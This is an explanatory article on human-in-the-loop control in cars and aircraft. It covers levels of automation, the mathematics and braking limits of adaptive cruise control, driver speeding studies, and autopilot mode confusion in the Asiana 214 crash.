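# Human-in-the-loop control in cars, aircraft and military drones, and what it costs in autonomy

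## What it means to keep a human in the control loop

Human-in-the-loop control means giving a machine part of a task while a person keeps some power to direct, watch, approve or stop what it does. Examples include a driver whose car steers itself on the motorway, a pilot who has set a heading on the autopilot, and an officer who must authorise a drone's missile strike. People usually defend the arrangement on grounds of safety. It also limits the machine's autonomy, since a machine that waits for a person, or that can only go where a person is ready to take over, does less than it otherwise could. How much autonomy it loses depends a good deal on the stage of its operation at which the person is involved.

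### The loop and the places in it

A control loop uses feedback, as a home heating system does. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, the thermostat compares the reading with the target temperature, a simple rule determines whether heat is needed, and the boiler turns on or off. As the room warms, the reading changes and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the difference between the target and the reading the error. If the target is 20 °C and the reading is 18 °C, the error is 2 degrees, and the boiler runs until the error is roughly zero. Because every action changes the next reading, the loop can correct for disturbances that are not measured directly, such as an open window, but not for a broken thermometer or a badly chosen target.

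A person can have several roles in this loop. Someone with an electric heater and no thermostat does everything, from feeling cold to flicking the switch. With a thermostat, the person only sets the goal and perhaps monitors the system, touching the radiators now and then and shutting off the boiler if something seems wrong. A heating system connected to a phone allows two more arrangements. The boiler can stay off until the owner taps "yes", which is approval, or start in ten minutes unless the owner taps "cancel", which is a veto. The two look nearly the same on the screen, but if the owner is asleep, the boiler starts only under the veto.

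A human is *in the loop* if the machine cannot take a given action until a person decides on it or approves it. A human is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the machine acts and no person can intervene in time.

The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" each apply to a particular action, and a single machine takes many. A drone may correct its own balance many times a second with nobody involved and still be unable to fire without a person's decision. US policy on autonomous weapons likewise depends on one action, the selection of the target. Whether a person is on the loop or out of it depends on whether they have time to intervene. A stop button gives control only to someone who can notice the problem, decide and press it before the harm is done. An airbag deploys too quickly for that,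 so adding a stop button would still leave the human out of the loop. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons among the devices that leave no time for a human to step in.

Most of the systems in cars, aircraft and drones run under *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine handles moment-to-moment control. An experimental robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s is a simple example. To unscrew a nut, the operator guided the arm to it, recorded the position with a button and entered a short program that told the arm to grip the nut, turn it half a turn and pull. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, went back and turned it again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program ended.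 The operator only had to watch, and could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. Takeover was a problem even in this small system, because the arm had moved under computer control while the stick had not, and the two had to be realigned before manual control could resume.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators watch a program run and have a great deal of responsibility but very little to do.

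### Levels and functions of automation

The best-known attempt to measure how much a machine does comes from the same undersea research. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and set out ten levels of automation. Their table ran to three pages. Later writers usually print a condensed version, which goes roughly as follows.

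- At level 1 the person does everything.
- At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options: first a full set, then a short list, then a single suggestion.
- At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before it happens.
- At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first. It then informs the person always, or only on request, or only when its own program calls for it.
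- At level 10 the computer decides and acts without reference to anyone.

Level 5 is the highest level with a human in the loop, and level 6 puts the human on the loop. Above level 6, whether the human is still on the loop depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A pilot who learns that the autopilot has begun a turn can turn back, but a person who learns of an explosion cannot undo it.

The ladder became far more influential than its makers intended. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan remarked in 2000 on how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. Shneiderman objects that a single scale from human to machine control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control.

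A more immediate difficulty is that one number cannot describe a machine that automates some parts of a job more than others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the job into four functions, which roughly match the four steps of the thermostat: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation.

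Satellite navigation in a car is highly automated in the first two functions: it fixes the car's position and works out the routes and the delays on each. It is less automated in the third, where it offers two or three routes and the driver picks one. It does nothing in the fourth, because the driver turns the wheel. Old-fashioned cruise control is nearly the reverse. The driver watches the traffic, judges the gaps and chooses a speed, and the machine works the throttle. The term "semi-autonomous" fits both devices but doesn't show which functions are automated.

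The split also matters when judging what a human decision is worth. A person may perform the whole deciding function, with no action possible until they press a button, yet know only what automated sensors and software have selected for the screen. That person is in the loop by the definition above, but the definition does not establish how much control they have. Parasuraman and colleagues made the related point that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work.

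### The driving levels

The standard vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which defines six levels of driving automation. The table follows the wording of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026 revision). The "fallback" is whoever must deal with the situation when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

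| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, with support for steering *or* speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | System, under the driver's supervision | Driver | Driver |
| 3 (conditional automation) | System, under defined conditions | System | Driver, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
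| 4 | System, under defined conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

SAE International has replaced the names in brackets with longer descriptions of what the driver must do, but the older names are still in common use.

The levels correspond closely to parts of the feedback loop. SAE International (2016) treated driving as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the car in its lane and at its speed, and a wider one detects other road users and hazards and responds to them. Level 1 automates part of the innermost loop. Level 2 automates all of it but has only a limited ability to detect and respond to events. Levels 3 to 5 automate both loops. Deciding whether, when and where to travel is not part of the driving task at any level, so a person would still set the goal for even a Level 5 car.

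A Level 2 driver watches the road and is on the loop. At Level 3 the car does the watching, but it still depends on the person to step in, so "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" all fit badly. At Level 4 the car also takes over the job of getting itself to safety when something goes wrong.

An SAE level applies to whichever driving feature is switched on, and one car may offer features at several levels. The level describes the role the design assigns to a person, even if the person isn't performing it. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is still the driver. So a Level 2 car "has a human supervisor" in the sense that someone has a duty to supervise it, whether or not they are watching the road.

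Most of the practical experience is with Level 2. Most carmakers now offer it in at least some models, according to Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In China, its penetration in passenger vehicles has reached 70.5 percent, by industry ministry data cited in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Mercedes-Benz brought Level 3 to American buyers in the 2024 model year. Level 4 exists only in ride-hailing, freight and delivery fleets, and Level 5, as Mueller says, does not exist.

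### The case for keeping a person

The oldest argument for keeping a human in the loop is that designers cannot foresee everything. In undersea work in the 1970s, a machine could repeat a fixed task, but many tasks were different each time, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could handle them alone. Today, Shneiderman similarly argues that well-understood and predictable jobs, such as changing gear or controlling a skid on a normal road, suit high automation with little human control, while poorly understood jobs in changing surroundings need a person as well.

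This is an empirical claim, and how well it holds depends on the job. Driving in a mapped city may be becoming more predictable. Mueller reports a 2026 study in which Waymo's driverless robotaxis had police-reportable crashes at a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same cities and years. That is strong evidence against the idea that a car needs a human at the wheel to be safe. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because the study compared the robotaxis with people driving by themselves, not with Waymos that had an attentive supervisor on board.

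A second argument concerns values and law. Someone has to decide whether 20 °C is the right target for a thermostat, or whether arriving sooner is worth a slightly higher risk to a cyclist, because the thermostat and the car's software cannot. Removing the driver moves such choices to the designer, who makes them in advance for every car. Mueller argues that how many lives self-driving cars save will depend partly on whether their makers put crash avoidance ahead of the wishes of customers who would like to exceed the speed limit. The argument for a human on the spot is strongest where the judgement depends on details that no one could have written down beforehand, as when a soldier must tell a fighter from a civilian.

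The third argument is that somebody should be answerable. In the United States that is usually the driver (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). But the person who is answerable may not be able to prevent the accident. In October 2025 a Changan car in driver-assistance mode hit a broken-down semi-trailer on a Chinese expressway and killed a family of three. The car failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation named the driver's over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. China's new mandatory standards will shift some legal responsibility to the carmaker, but only at Levels 3 and 4.

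*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) questions the design choice of turning an active controller into a passive monitor, especially when society still holds that person responsible for the result. A human kept in the loop mainly to be held responsible may add little to safety. Kahn and colleagues compared cases from cars, airliners and air defence and concluded that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, but they still think a well-judged mix of human and technical safeguards is the best available option.

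### What the person costs

Against these benefits stand four kinds of cost: delay, restricted operating conditions, staff, and lost reach when the link to the human fails.

Keeping a human in the control loop adds delay, because people take time to notice, understand and respond. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres every second, so it travels 60 metres during a two-second delay. When a device must act faster than any person can respond, as an airbag must, requiring human approval would defeat its purpose.

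Restricted operating conditions are harder to attribute to the need for a human. If a design relies on a person to take over, its maker has reason to confine it to roads, speeds and weather in which a takeover is likely to succeed. But Level 4 cars, which don't need anyone inside to be ready to take over, also have narrow limits, set by what their sensors and software can handle. Only the part of a restriction that exists because a person must be ready counts as autonomy lost to human control, and separating it from the rest takes some care.

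Staff costs are easy to underestimate because they remain after the driver is removed. Level 4 fleets employ remote assistants to help the vehicles. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published guidance on how to train, qualify and periodically retrain these assistants, which AVSC (2026) presents as a basis for programmes that can grow with the fleets. The labour saving depends on fan-out, the number of machines one operator can manage at once. Assigning one operator to each vehicle saves no labour over a driver, but assigning one to fifty saves a great deal if the vehicles do not all need help at the same time.

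Finally, a machine that needs approval from a remote human depends on its communication link. If terrain, distance or enemy jamming breaks an aircraft's radio link to the ground, the aircraft has to wait, turn back or give up the task, even when everything on board is working. A designer can avoid this by letting the aircraft carry on alone, but then no human is in the loop while the link is down.

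## Cruise control and the driver's share of the task

Plain cruise control uses the same feedback loop as a thermostat. The driver sets a target speed, and the controller compares it with the measured speed many times a second and adjusts the throttle according to the difference.

### Holding a speed

A simple boiler is either on or off, but a throttle can open by any amount, so the controller needs a rule for how far to open it. The usual rule is proportional-integral control:

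u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt

Here u is the throttle command, e is the error, and ∫e dt is the running total of the error over time. Kp and Ki are fixed numbers, called gains, that set how strongly the controller responds to the error and to its running total, respectively.

Suppose a car needs 20 percent throttle to hold 110 km/h on the flat and 30 percent on a hill. The controller detects the drop in speed but not the slope. If it applies a fixed 20 percent throttle and Kp adds 5 points for every km/h of error, the extra 10 points require an error of 2 km/h, so the car climbs the whole hill at about 108 km/h. It can't get back to 110, because the error would then be zero and the extra throttle would disappear. A larger Kp reduces the shortfall but doesn't eliminate it, and it makes the response harsher. In a cruise control tutorial from the University of Western Ontario, raising Kp enough to bring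 the error close to zero makes the simulated car accelerate from 0 to 10 m/s in under half a second, which a real car generally cannot do.

The integral term solves the problem because it keeps its value when the error returns to zero. While the car is below its set speed, the running total grows and opens the throttle further. If Ki adds half a point per second for each km/h of error, an average error of 1 km/h over 20 seconds supplies the missing 10 points. The car is then back at 110 km/h and the proportional term is zero. After the crest, the total is too large for the flat road, so the car runs slightly fast until negative errors reduce the total.

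On a hill so steep that full throttle cannot hold the speed, the controller's running total of speed error would keep growing, and the car would surge on the far side. Engineers call this windup. python-control's *Cruise control*, a worked example that follows Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, includes protection against it.

The driver can override the controller with either pedal. Touching the brake puts the system on standby until the driver switches it on again. Pressing the accelerator, for example to overtake, adds power until the driver releases it, and the car then returns to the set speed. The pedals work differently because a driver who brakes has usually seen a reason to slow down, and it would be dangerous for the car to speed up again as soon as the driver released the brake. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink,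 2022) calls this kind of arrangement traded control, in which person and machine do the same task at different times, whereas in shared control both act on the task at once.

### Holding a distance

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) adds a radar, a camera or another sensor that measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is changing. The driver now sets two goals, a speed and a gap. The usual rule for the gap is

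d = d0 + h·v

where d0 is the distance to leave at a standstill, h is the time gap and v is the car's speed. With d0 at 5 metres and h at 1.5 seconds, the car keeps 20 metres back at 36 km/h and 59 metres back at 130 km/h. Apart from the fixed 5 metres, the follower always has the same 1.5 seconds before it reaches the place where the leader is now.

The international standard for ACC, ISO 15622 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2018), defines the time gap as distance divided by speed and sets a minimum of 0.8 seconds. It also requires at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds at speeds above about 29 km/h. Its minimum distance is the larger of a fixed distance and the shortest time gap multiplied by speed, whereas the formula above adds the two.

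A controller still has to get the car to the right gap. *Effect of adaptive cruise control systems on mixed traffic flow* models this with one equation (T here replaces the original symbol for the car's mechanical response time):

T·dv/dt + v = (Δx − D + T·Δv) / h

Δx is the distance between the two cars, including one car's length, D is a fixed distance, and Δv is how much faster the leader is going. The right-hand side is a target speed, and the car's own speed moves towards it. When both cars travel steadily at the same speed, dv/dt and Δv are zero and the equation reduces to the gap rule, Δx = D + h·v. When the leader brakes, the Δv term lowers the target speed as soon as the leader is slower, before the gap has shrunk much.

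Under the ISO standard, the car either holds its set speed or keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, "whichever speed is lower", and switches between the two automatically. This saves the driver a good deal of work, but it also means the car can speed up without a new instruction. A driver who set 130 km/h and then spent ten minutes behind a lorry at 90 may have forgotten the setting by the time the lorry turns off and the car accelerates.

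Lane centring uses the same kind of loop to control the steering. A camera finds the lane markings, and the system measures the car's sideways distance from the middle of the lane and steers to reduce that error. Mueller explains that ACC and lane centring are each Level 1 systems, and that the two together, as in Ford's BlueCruise or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, make Level 2. The driver then has little left to do with hands or feet and mainly supervises.

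### Why the car brakes gently

ACC has an authority limit, a designed cap on how hard it may brake. According to *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019), ISO 15622 recommends a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² at low speed, falling to 3.5 m/s² at high speed. The standard's 2018 edition is still current, although ISO has circulated a draft replacement to members. Braking must also build up gradually. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) gives the standard's limit above 72 km/h as an average increase of 2.5 m/s² per second, so reaching the full 3.5 m/s² takes about 1.4 seconds.

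The brakes can slow a car much harder than this, at about 8 m/s² when a driver stamps on the pedal on a dry road. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) examined Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, along with data from commercial ACC systems, and found that these systems restrict braking, especially at high speed. Two cars recorded in traffic for the study went from about 55 mph (89 km/h) to a stop in ten seconds. Their deceleration averaged only 2.5 m/s² but peaked at about 5, almost double the limit seen in the ACC data. A car with that limit could have matched the average but not the peak, so it would have closed on the car ahead when that car was braking hardest.

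The cap is partly for comfort, since ACC is a convenience feature that brakes many times on an ordinary journey, and partly to limit the effect of false detections. De Winter and colleagues explain that, because sensors are noisy and traffic is hard to predict, a stricter threshold for reacting to hazards reduces false alarms but may leave too little time to respond. They also cite reports from drivers whose cars braked with no vehicle ahead. If ACC wrongly detects an obstacle for one second at motorway speed, braking that builds up gradually slows the car by less than 5 km/h. Full emergency braking for that second would slow it by about 29 km/h, with another car perhaps 40 metres behind.

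Gentle braking is a disadvantage when the obstacle is real, because the car needs more distance to stop. For example, a car travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) might detect a stationary queue 150 metres ahead. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration, plus the distance it covers before braking starts.

| Who brakes | Distance needed to stop | Result at 150 m |
|---|---|---|
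| ACC, at 3.5 m/s² immediately | 186 m | Hits the queue at about 57 km/h |
| ACC, building up to 3.5 m/s² over 1.4 s | 211 m | Hits the queue at about 75 km/h |
| Driver alone, at 8 m/s² after 1.5 s | 136 m | Stops 14 m short |
| ACC with gradual build-up, then the driver at 8 m/s² after 1.5 s | 122 m | Stops 28 m short |

In this example, the car crashes if ACC brakes alone, but an alert driver can stop in time. Without ACC, the driver must be braking fully within 1.9 seconds of the 150-metre point, but has about 3.1 seconds if ACC is already slowing the car. The cap on ACC's braking therefore makes the driver part of the safety design. ACC handles ordinary variations in traffic and gains some time in an emergency, but the driver must do the hard braking.

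Even this assumes that ACC responds to the queue at all, and the ISO standard does not generally require a response to stationary or slow-moving targets. "Slow-moving" means below a tenth of the car's own speed, so at 130 km/h a queue moving at 12 km/h also falls outside the requirement. If a system ignores stationary targets, the standard requires at least a statement in the owner's manual. Radar has long had difficulty with stationary targets because a parked car can look much like a sign or a bridge, since all of them approach at exactly the moving car's speed. Full-speed-range systems will try to stop behind a vehicle they are already tracking, but they may not respond to a queue that comes into view round a bend, leaving the driver with 1.9 seconds and no help from the system.

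Automatic emergency braking, a separate backup with a good safety record, covers part of the gap. It can brake hard because it waits until a collision is close, when a false alarm is less likely. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a system that triggers 0.8 seconds before impact. At 130 km/h, that leaves 29 metres, enough to soften the crash but far too little to avoid it. Newer systems have to do better. Mueller reports that by September 2029 a US rule will require nearly all new light vehicles to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 90 mph (145 km/h).

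The braking cap exists mainly because detection is unreliable, and it is tolerable because a driver is there to brake harder. The cap therefore only partly gives up autonomy for the sake of human control. A car with nobody ready to take over would need full use of its brakes, and sensors reliable enough to justify it.

### What drivers do with the spare capacity

A driver who no longer has to manage the pedals could put the spare effort into watching the road, but some drivers use it to go faster. De Winter and colleagues call this behavioural adaptation, meaning that people change how they act in response to a safety feature and so lose some of its benefit. They cite a 1998 simulator experiment in which people drove faster with adaptive cruise control (ACC) than without it.

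The best-known road study is *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The researchers lent 40 Boston-area drivers either a Range Rover Evoque with ACC or a Volvo S90 with ACC and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring, for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, the probability of speeding was 77 percent under manual control, 95 percent with ACC and 96 percent with lane centring added. When drivers sped, they averaged 6.1 mph over the limit under manual control, 7.0 mph with ACC and 7.1 mph with both systems.

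IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) translates the extra 1 mph or so into a 10 percent higher risk of a fatal crash. The study did not examine any crashes, and the figure comes from a standard formula linking speed to crash outcomes. It does not account for other changes that IIHS associates with ACC, such as longer following distances, less tailgating and fewer lane changes, any of which might offset the extra speed. The drivers also chose when to switch the systems on, so some of the extra speed may come from drivers using them when they already planned to drive fast on an open road.

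AAA Foundation's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) reported mixed results from two sets of recordings from cars with both ACC and lane-keeping assistance. Among 30 people who drove their own cars for about a year, speeding appeared in 11 percent of the sampled clips with both systems on, compared with 17.5 percent in similar conditions with the systems available but unused. Among 120 people who borrowed a car for four weeks, it appeared in 19 percent with the systems on and 16 percent with them off. The IIHS drivers also borrowed cars for about four weeks, so some of the extra speeding may come from trying out an unfamiliar system and could fade with ownership. Thirty owners are too few to settle the question, and the two projects measured speeding differently.

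Drivers using ACC set the speed themselves. In both of the IIHS cars, they could raise it by 5 mph at the touch of a button, which may explain part of the result. IIHS suggests that carmakers could cap the set speed or tie it to the posted limit, provided this does not put risky drivers off using ACC altogether. If this worked, it would make the car safer by taking a little control away from the driver.

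Drivers can also give their spare attention to things other than driving. With both systems on, the owners' odds of doing a secondary task that involved their eyes or hands were 80 percent higher than when they drove the same cars without the systems. The borrowers showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because they did not yet trust the systems. Lane centring seems to matter more than ACC. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers using Pilot Assist were more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually, but drivers using ACC alone were not. A driver who still has to steer must look at the road every few seconds or leave the lane. Lane centring removes that reminder but does not enable the car to brake any harder.

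## How an aircraft autopilot divides the work with its pilots

An autopilot uses the same kind of feedback loop as cruise control, but nests several so that each one sets the target for the loop inside it. Pilots can step in at any loop, so they need to keep track of which one is in control and its target.

### Three nested loops

The innermost loop holds the aircraft's attitude, meaning how far the nose points up or down and how far the wings bank. Motors called servos move the control surfaces to keep it on target. The middle loop holds a heading, an altitude or a speed, mostly by changing the inner loop's target. For a turn, the simplest rule is

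target bank = K × (target heading − current heading)

up to a cap. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US aviation regulator, puts the usual cap at 30 degrees or less. Suppose K is 1, the cap is 25 degrees and the pilot selects a heading 60 degrees to the right. The aircraft banks to 25 degrees and stays there until 25 degrees of turn remain. The target bank then shrinks with the error, and the wings come level as the aircraft reaches the new heading.

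The inner loop has to be much faster than the middle one. If the target bank changed faster than the aircraft could roll, the aircraft would weave from side to side. *Successive loop closure*, a set of notes on autopilot design, therefore lists how far apart the two loops' speeds are as one of the things a designer must choose.

The outer loop follows the route. The pilots type a series of waypoints into the flight management computer, which works out the course to each one in turn. They can also use the middle loop directly, by turning knobs on a panel to set a heading, altitude, airspeed or rate of descent. If an air traffic controller asks for a heading of 270 degrees, the pilot dials in 270 and engages the heading mode, and the autopilot stops following the programmed route. According to the FAA, it will then fly that heading "until fuel starvation". The pilots enter nothing in the inner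 loop, but they can replace it by switching the autopilot off and flying by hand.

Two other devices share the work. The autothrottle is roughly a cruise control for the engines, and on a Boeing 777 it physically moves the thrust levers. The flight director calculates the pitch and bank needed to reach the targets and shows them as bars on the pilot's display. The autopilot follows this guidance when it is on, and the pilot can follow the bars by hand when it is off. The FAA lists confusion about whether the autopilot or the pilot is following the guidance as a common error.

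The autopilot makes the constant small corrections, usually more precisely than a person would over many hours, which gives the crew more time to plan and to talk to controllers. On a suitably equipped airliner, it can also land in fog too thick for a pilot to land by eye, by following radio beams that an instrument landing system sends along the approach path.

The crew still has to choose sensible targets, check that the aircraft is following them and take over if it isn't. On the light aircraft the FAA chapter covers, an autopilot set to climb faster than the engine can manage will stall the aircraft.

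### Modes, and what the display leaves out

A pilot can change an aircraft's speed with the thrust levers or with the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose. Lowering the nose speeds the aircraft up, and raising it slows the aircraft down. An automatic system can hold a speed either way, and the 777's uses one or the other depending on its mode.

| Pitch mode | Thrust mode | What the elevator does | What the thrust does |
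|---|---|---|---|
| V/S (vertical speed) | SPD (speed) | Holds the selected rate of climb or descent | Holds the selected airspeed |
| FLCH SPD (flight level change) | THR (thrust) | Holds the selected airspeed | Powers the climb or descent to the selected altitude |
| FLCH SPD (flight level change) | HOLD | Holds the selected airspeed | Stays wherever the levers are |

The speed knob therefore has different effects depending on the mode. If a pilot dials in a lower speed in V/S, the thrust levers move back. In FLCH SPD, the nose comes up instead, and a descending aircraft descends more slowly. Modes can also change without anyone pressing a button at that moment. When the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, the autopilot switches from climbing to holding that altitude. A pilot can also arm a mode that engages several minutes later, when the aircraft meets the runway's radio beam.

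Labels at the top of each pilot's main display show the current thrust, roll and pitch modes. "HOLD, LOC, FLCH SPD" means that the autothrottle isn't moving the thrust levers, the aircraft is lining up with the runway's radio beam, and the elevator is holding the speed. The labels don't show whether the aircraft will climb or descend, which depends on whether the selected altitude is above or below the aircraft. And if the autopilot is off, the pilot has to work the elevator to hold the speed. To predict the next minute of flight, a pilot therefore has to check the selected targets and whether the autopilot is on, as well as the labels.

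Sarter and Woods write in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* that having more modes to choose from gives a supervisor flexibility, but also requires them to know more about the system and give more attention to tracking it. Mode confusion occurs when the pilot is wrong about which mode is active or what it does. The problem persisted in 2022, when the FAA warned 777 and 787 operators in *Autopilot Flight Director System* that crews could mismanage the modes on take-off if the system had latched in altitude hold.

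### The second pilot as a second loop

Airlines guard against such mistakes by giving the two pilots different jobs. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring usually handles the radio, moves the flaps and landing gear on request, and checks that the aircraft is doing what the two of them agreed. If it isn't, the monitoring pilot calls out the difference and the flying pilot corrects it. The monitoring pilot acts as the sensor in this second feedback loop, which would be lost if only one pilot flew the aircraft.

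Pilots are also supposed to announce and confirm mode changes. The crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 did this correctly about four minutes before their Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The flying pilot selected the vertical speed mode, the monitoring pilot called "V/S", the flying pilot gave the new descent rate as "one thousand", and the monitoring pilot answered "check". These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, which James Albright reproduces at length in a case study. Two and a half minutes later, the flying pilot changed modes again without announcing it.

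### Asiana 214

The flying pilot, a captain training on the 777, had 9,684 flight hours but only 33.5 in the 777 with an instructor (Lacagnina, 2014, *Mismanaged Descent*). The monitoring pilot was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, and a relief first officer observed from behind them. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that gives vertical guidance was out of service, so the trainee had to judge the descent without it. He had never done this in a 777 outside the simulator.

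The aircraft was close to the right path 14 nautical miles out, when a controller asked the crew to slow to 180 knots and hold that speed until 5 miles from the airport. The autopilot was in flight level change speed mode (FLCH SPD), so when the crew selected the lower speed, it raised the nose and cut the descent rate to about 300 feet per minute. The trainee changed to vertical speed mode (V/S) but did not descend fast enough to get back to the right path. At 5 miles, the aircraft was still about 400 feet too high.

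Following normal procedure, he had by then set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing. He then selected FLCH SPD, hoping to descend faster, but the aircraft began to climb because it was below 3,000 feet.

| Seconds before impact | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1,550 ft | 172 knots | The trainee selects FLCH SPD, and the thrust levers start to advance |
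| 81 | 1,500 ft | 169 knots | He disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers back. They reach idle four seconds later, and the autothrottle changes to HOLD |
| 55 | 1,000 ft | 151 knots | The aircraft is 243 ft too high and descending at 1,500 ft per minute |
| 35 | 500 ft | 137 knots | The speed reaches its target, with the engines still at idle |
| 19 | 219 ft | 122 knots | All four guidance lights beside the runway show red, for too low |
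| 11 | 124 ft | 114 knots | A caution alert sounds |
| 7 | 90 ft | 110 knots | The instructor calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 ft | 103 knots | The control column shakes to warn of a stall |
| 0 | Seawall | 106 knots | The landing gear and rear fuselage strike the seawall |

For the first 42 seconds after the change to HOLD, the falling airspeed looked right because the crew wanted to slow to 137 knots. The problem became visible only when the speed fell below 137. The crew then had about 24 seconds to notice it before it was too late for a go-around, in which a crew abandons the landing and climbs away. The alert sounded almost exactly as those 24 seconds ended. Its designers had meant it for cruising flight, where a crew has height to spare, and had not allowed for the time that idling engines need to build up thrust.

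Meanwhile, the trainee was raising the nose to avoid sinking too low. He later told investigators that he feared four red lights would mean failing the flight. Without more thrust, raising the nose slowed the aircraft further. Three passengers died, and 49 people suffered serious injuries.

### What the crew believed

The trainee thought that the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed, and that if a pilot moved the levers by hand, it would take over again as soon as the pilot let go. It does not do this in HOLD mode. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that Boeing added the mode to give pilots more control. On older models, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly. In HOLD, they can move the levers while it stays engaged, and it does not move them afterwards, so the mode also removed the protection that the trainee was counting on.

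The display had already shown HOLD six minutes before the crash, but it was harmless then because the autopilot was controlling the speed with the elevator. Once the trainee switched the autopilot off, no automatic system was controlling the speed. The autothrottle's "wake-up" feature would normally have added thrust at low speed, but it did not work in HOLD. The trainee expected something like the low-speed protection on the Airbus he had flown before.

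The crew nearly fixed the problem by accident. Asiana pilots on visual approaches had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. Because the autopilot was already off, having both flight directors off at once would have returned the autothrottle to SPD mode, which would have held 137 knots. But the instructor switched off only the trainee's flight director and left his own on. According to *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation on the investigation, the 777 manuals did not mention this reset.

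Other people had misunderstood the system too. A ground instructor at Asiana had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times and described this to trainees as an "anomaly", though the system was working as designed. In 2010 an FAA test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed to find the same behaviour in a 787. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, wrote in a partly dissenting statement that Boeing then clarified the 787's manuals but did nothing for the 777. His claim about the 777 may be slightly too strong, since a simulator instructor who had been training Asiana's pilots since 2006 told investigators that he had learned of the exception from a 2012 update to the 777 manual. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that an interface can lead even highly trained users to rely too much on automation.

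### Why the second loop failed

A green box highlighted the change to HOLD on the display for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. When the trainee selected FLCH SPD, the instructor was probably attending to the flaps, which he had to delay until the aircraft slowed below 170 knots. A callout could have alerted him to the new mode. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports the investigators' view that the training flight had blurred the two roles: the instructor started more actions than a monitoring pilot normally would, and the trainee was more deferential than a flying pilot should be. Each may also have thought the other was responsible for ordering a go-around.

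A second pilot is good at catching a slip, such as a wrong number or a forgotten switch, but less good at catching a false belief that both pilots share. The instructor, like the trainee, assumed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so he had less reason to check it. Investigators estimated that he took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was low. The trainee took at least 24 seconds. The crew monitored the descent rate better, where everyone knew the rule and no automatic system appeared to be controlling it. The observer called "sink rate" three times, and the pilots slowed the descent, though not promptly.

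A simpler check, Asiana's requirement that an approach be stable by 500 feet, should still have stopped the landing. At that height the speed was correct, but the plane was descending too fast and its engines were at idle, so the rule required a go-around. The crew continued, as crews do in about 97 percent of unstable approaches, according to industry figures in the NTSB's report.

### Blame and remedies

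The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists four crew errors as probable causes: the pilots mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, the crew monitored the airspeed inadequately, and they aborted the landing too late. It lists as contributing factors the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, poor descriptions of these systems in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, non-standard communication, gaps in the trainee's preparation, weak supervision and fatigue.

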